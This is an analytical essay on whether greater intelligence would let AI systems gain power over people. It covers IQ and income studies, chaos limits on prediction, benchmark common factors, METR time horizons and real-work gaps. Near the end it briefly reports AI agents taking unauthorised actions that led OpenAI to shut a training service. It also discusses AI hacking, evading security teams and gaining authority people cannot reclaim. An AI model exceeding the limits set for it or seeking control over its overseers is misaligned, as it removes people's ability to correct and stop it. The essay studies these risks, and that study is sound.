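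In Terviö's records, the average Finnish conscript born in 1962 scored 5.05 on the army's nine-point scale. The average rose to 5.87 before the army adjusted the scale in 1996, a gain equivalent to about 6 IQ points in little more than a decade. Genes can't have changed that fast, so something in Finnish schools, homes or health must have raised the scores. Strenze also suggests that economies may grow faster when they put talented people in the jobs that need them, so two countries with the same average intelligence could grow at very different rates.

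Jones may still be right that one person's intelligence benefits others, but the evidence from nations doesn't separate causes well enough to show how large the effect is. The ten-step arithmetic would also apply to firms staffed by AI, and firms that made fewer mistakes would have the advantage.

### Minds outside the human range

All of these studies compare people with other people. The highest score on the Swedish army's scale covers the top 4 percent of men, so a man who is cleverer than 97 percent of men gets the same score as the cleverest man in a million. A superintelligent machine would be much further outside the range of ability these studies cover.

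Extending the human results in a straight line quickly leads to nonsense. If income has a correlation of 0.23 with intelligence, each standard deviation of intelligence goes with 0.23 standard deviations of income. The median head of a large Swedish company is in the top 0.1 percent for income, about 3.1 standard deviations above average. For intelligence alone to predict that income, a person would need to be 3.1 / 0.23, or more than 13, standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 300. IQ scores only rank people against each other, and fewer than one person in 10<sup>40</sup> would rank that high, so the score describes no actual person and can't be used to work out what such a mind could do.

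In an AI Impacts essay on counterarguments to the case for AI risk, Katja Grace argues that the evidence from humans should make us doubt that intelligence is an overwhelming advantage. She grants that intelligence helps people gain power, but points out that money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy do too, and that an AI might start with little of these. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also notes that elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than their voters, as Dal Bó and colleagues found, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

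Mensa is the weakest of these examples, since its members all scored well on a test but aren't working towards a common goal. The income figures are better evidence, but they compare people, who differ from each other much less than a machine might differ from them. The most intelligent person in Sweden still needs sleep, has one pair of hands and reads at most a few times as fast as the neighbours. Studies of Swedes can't show what would happen if one of them could do a year's thinking in a week.

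Grace anticipates part of this reply, pointing out that the gap between mediocre and excellent human performance is often large enough for a decisive advantage to be noticeable. This answer works well for skills such as chess, where experts easily beat beginners, but less well for speed and copying, in which people hardly vary. The human evidence therefore counts against the idea that *any* clear advantage in intelligence brings control, but leaves open what a different kind of advantage would bring.

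### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggested a more useful way to put the question. Economists ask how much one more worker adds to a farm's harvest if the land and tools stay the same. The first few workers add a lot, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing because there isn't enough land. Amodei proposes likewise asking how much a little more intelligence adds to a particular task, and what limits the task when intelligence is plentiful.

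Amodei lists several things that could limit what AI achieves. Experiments take time, some data don't exist yet, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow things down, and physics sets unbreakable limits. He expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles eventually, but not at once. His best guess is that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what would otherwise have taken biology 50 to 100. That would be an extraordinary change, but far slower than in stories where a machine transforms the world within days.

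Like Carlsmith's list of abilities, this approach replaces one general claim about intelligence with many narrower ones. For example, the returns to intelligence may be very high in mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments.

Slow experiments limit an AI less than they seem to, because better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. An AI that did all the thinking in an afternoon would only cut the total from ten years to eight. But suppose that only one drug in ten passes its trials. If the AI chose drugs well enough that one in two passed, researchers would need an average of two sets of trials for each success instead of ten. How much better an AI could choose depends on how well existing data predict which drugs will work, and nobody knows that in advance.

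Sometimes people have the data for years before anyone has the right idea. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A cleverer mind might have seen this much sooner. In other cases, no amount of cleverness would help. If two theories of physics make the same predictions for every experiment done so far, even a perfect reasoner can't tell which is true without a new experiment. Nor can it tell what a minister privately intends, unless someone can get the minister to reveal it.

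### Chaos and control

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts in 2023, used a pinball machine to show how severely this limits prediction. Suppose each bounce multiplies any error in our knowledge of the ball's position by five, so that an initial error of *e* becomes 5<sup>*n*</sup> × *e* after *n* bounces. Someone who knows the position to within a tenth of a millimetre will be wrong by more than the width of the ball, about 2.5 centimetres, after four bounces. Someone who knows it to within the width of an atom will be that far wrong after about twelve, so a millionfold improvement in measurement extends the prediction by only about eight bounces.

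If wars, markets and elections are chaotic in this way, a superintelligent planner could predict only a little further ahead than a good human one. Its long-term plans would go wrong about as often as ours, since they would depend on events it couldn't foresee either.

Defenders of the AI risk argument reply that many goals don't require such foresight. A good pinball player can't predict the twelfth bounce but still keeps the ball in play by watching it and flipping when it comes near. Each flip stops earlier prediction errors from growing. A salesman also doesn't need to know how a conversation will end if he can adjust after each answer. Other tasks involve hardly any chaos. A program with a security hole usually has the same hole every time it runs, so an AI only has to find it to break in.

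The reply is strong, and it shows that limits on prediction are not the same as limits on control. But quick reactions and frequent corrections help only an agent that can already act on events as they unfold, as a pinball player can with the flippers. A company that wants lower tariffs doesn't need to know who will win the election if it gives money to both candidates, but doing so depends more on having a lot of money than on forecasting well.

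## Whether AI success on tests carries over to action

AI companies mostly demonstrate progress with tests in which a model proves theorems, answers science questions or writes programs, but the human-dominance argument ends with a claim about action. Test scores predict people's education and jobs moderately well, but a machine could get the same score with very different abilities.

### Strange intelligence

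Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect this. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. The definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that reducing it to a single score requires arbitrary choices about how to list every kind of task, how much each one matters and how to combine the results. Two equally plausible scoring schemes might rate the same AI very differently.

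Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, skill at such puzzles may go with a wider set of abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is at best a correlation within one species. They conclude that a high IQ score does not warrant any claim about a machine's broader abilities. A model trained on a great many puzzles can score well because of that training, even if it lacks the abilities that may accompany a high score in people.

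Sceptics can't generalise from one test either. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a ridiculous mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people may be caught off guard if they expect machines to become just like us before surpassing us.

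Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single scale would lose less information if different abilities were strongly correlated. They think abilities correlate poorly across animal species and, to some extent, within them. Among AI models, however, scores on different tests are closely correlated.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

Epoch AI compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

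Statisticians often explain such a pattern with a *common factor*, a single unobserved quantity that affects every score. In the simplest version, the score of model *i* on test *j* is

*x*<sub>*ij*</sub> = λ<sub>*j*</sub> *g*<sub>*i*</sub> + *e*<sub>*ij*</sub>

Here *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much of the common factor the model has, and λ<sub>*j*</sub>, the test's *loading*, is how strongly the test depends on it. Everything else that affects the score, including luck and skills that only this test requires, is in *e*<sub>*ij*</sub>. If the quantities are standardized and the leftovers are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72.

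In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation among models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation and had similar positive weights for tests of science, programming and mathematics. Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which predicts a model's individual scores well.

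Other studies have found something similar, though they differ on the number of factors. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* reports a general factor among 591 models that took 12 tests. Larger models tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found a single factor with another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analyses more than 4,000 models, warns that leaderboard scores contain a lot of measurement noise. Purely random noise would weaken the correlations between tests, so it can't produce the common factor.

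These findings are the closest thing in AI research to direct support for the bridging premise. If one underlying ability improves everything a model does, then a model's improvement at proofs is a sign that it has also improved at planning, negotiation and everything else.

But a common factor shows only how the tested abilities are related. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities. A group of models could show a strong common factor on twelve written tests even if all of them were very bad at persuading a minister. If persuasion had a loading of 0.2 on that factor, its correlation with a test whose loading is 0.9 would be 0.18, but if its loading were 0.8, the correlation would be 0.72. We can't determine which loading is right from the twelve written tests,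 because none of them measures persuasion.

Progress over time can also create a common factor by itself. Among children aged two to twelve, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Suppose developers work separately on mathematics and persuasion, and each skill improves by 10 points a year. Among models released at the same moment, each skill has a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the two skills are uncorrelated. The skills would still have a correlation of 0.92 among models released evenly over six years, compared with 0.25 among models released within a single year.

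Epoch AI warns that the correlations between its benchmarks may partly reflect when the models were released. Some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The human studies largely avoid this problem because psychologists score IQ tests against people of the same age.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single ability, and developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay for each.

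A second, smaller pattern in the scores is slight evidence for the contingent world. After removing the common factor, Epoch AI found that some models did better on tasks that require acting, such as operating a computer, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these were Claude models from Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming agents. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant, but it looks a little like the difference between the mayor and the logician.

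The danger remains possible in the contingent world, because developers with enough money could keep raising every score, including those for strategy and persuasion. But they would have to choose to do so, and progress in mathematics would no longer suggest that the other abilities would follow.

The common factor is also not the same as general ability. *General capability*, a forum post about the difficulty of measuring AI progress, says that Epoch AI's index measures the tendency to score well on benchmarks, which gives only a distorted reflection of capability. It adds that the choice of benchmarks depends partly on the models. If people drop a test once most models pass it and replace it with one where models are just starting to make progress, the scores partly reflect those choices.

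### How long a task an agent can finish

Tests in which an AI has to *do* something are better evidence about action. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its method, which measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. METR gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results. In one form, the curve is

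P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and β is how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time, so *h* is called its 50 percent *time horizon*. If *h* is 8 hours and β is 1, the agent will succeed at 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can do, and not how long the agent can work, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

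Time horizons on these tasks grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, doubling a little less than twice a year, and grew faster in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Karnofsky used and who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this prediction already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

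The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) reported that its suite included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make any single horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon might really be 5 hours or 28.

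The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

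In November 2026 METR published results from a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Time horizons are better evidence for the bridging premise than written tests are. An agent debugging a complicated program over a long session has to try a fix, see what happens, and change its plan if the fix exposes another fault. The models that do best on written tests have generally also become better at this, which suggests that, at least in software, the step from thinking to acting is smaller than some critics imply.

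Software is an unusually favourable domain for carrying success on tests over to action. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or computer security, and they come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

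### From tests to ordinary work

METR (2025) warned that automatic scoring may overestimate how useful AI agents are in practice, because it can miss untidy formatting and poor code quality and is unreliable for judging documentation. METR also reports on its time horizons page that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

Epoch AI tested six leading models, including the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A high score on the best available measure of the common factor therefore did not guarantee competence at an ordinary office job. But a model can fall short of that standard and still be very useful, and many new employees might fall short of it too.

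OpenAI has a much larger record of agents at work, because its researchers use them every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

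OpenAI's agents are far from reliable. They finished 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on tasks of four to eight hours, the agents needed a person to step in at least once in more than half of their successes. Researchers also seldom used agents for high-level planning.

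In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), the software engineer whom Vinding quotes on Intel, compared figures like these with the horizons that benchmark scores imply. The horizon here is the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, an agent whose scores implied 80 percent success on 11-hour tasks would in practice reach that rate only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

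The ratio probably overstates the loss of ability. Naam had to convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, which adds a good deal of uncertainty. Critics also raised the problem of impossible tasks, which test designers can remove but a working researcher can't. If 15 percent of the experiments researchers hand over were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and if 20 percent were impossible, it would have to complete all the others. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

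Even so, such problems are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large. The gap counts against the simplest form of the bridging premise, that high scores translate directly into getting things done. Higher scores may still bring practical gains. In a METR pilot study, people spent eight hours trying to speed up a program for training AI, with help from a randomly assigned AI model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

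Some of the better model's advantage clearly carried over to the work. But the people in the study supplied whatever judgement the models lacked, and an AI acting against people would not have that help. The people also kept the benefit, so Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the result as an example of human ability rising with AI.

### Proving theorems and judging ideas

Models seem to be better at solving well-defined problems than at work that requires judgement. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, the hardest level. OpenAI reports that the same model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. We can't conclude from these scores that the model is worse at using computers than at mathematics,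 because each score depends on how difficult the test's designers made the questions.

METR's new suite tests judgement more directly. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI. METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

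The same article gives a plausible explanation. Companies improve models through reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every attempt. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds and reward the model if it works. The value of a research project may not be apparent for years, and people may disagree about it even then. If this explains the gap between mathematical ability and judgement, progress in mathematics is weak evidence of progress in judgement. The gap might close if a company found a quick and reliable way to score judgement, because it could then train models for it.

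An AI with poor judgement about research could still be very good at breaking into computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Carlsmith and Bostrom both list hacking among the abilities that bring power, so this score bears more directly on the conclusion than any FrontierMath score does. We should also expect hacking ability to improve quickly, because a program can immediately check whether a break-in has worked.

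### Customers, rivals and guards

METR's tasks and the FrontierMath problems are poor evidence about control because nobody in them tries to stop the AI. A hacking test is better evidence, but a perfect score against a fixed set of programs doesn't show how an AI would do against a security team that was watching for it.

Running a business would be a better test in some ways. A shopkeeper has to deal with customers who haggle, suppliers who deliver late, and competitors who may cut prices as soon as the shop does well. An AI that kept a real shop profitable for a year would show more of the mayor's kind of skill than one that proved a famous conjecture. Success in a simulated shop would be weaker evidence of that skill, particularly if the customers followed fixed rules that the AI could work out. Neither test would provide much evidence of how the AI would fare against people who wanted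 to close the shop and had the legal power to do so.

If a forecasting test asks about events that haven't happened yet, no model can have seen the answers in its training data. Such tests would also check Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will do no better than trained people at forecasting elections. But even an AI that forecast elections perfectly might have no way to change the results.

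AI agents have taken unauthorised actions with serious consequences, and in July 2026, after one such case, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, as Help Net Security reports. This is evidence that, outside tests, agents can sometimes get past the limits people set for them. It is weaker evidence that they could keep control of anything once people noticed, because OpenAI was able to turn the service off.

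The ability to earn trust may be the hardest to test. The mayor won five elections over many years, and each victory depended partly on what voters remembered of the previous term. No afternoon exam can measure this. The shipping company's owners let the AI set prices and then handle hiring only after it had done well for a long time. Researchers would learn more about how much authority people would give an AI, and how readily they would take it back, from watching such companies than from any benchmark. But companies rarely publish records of this, and a record showing that the owners could no longer take the authority back would come too late to serve as a warning.
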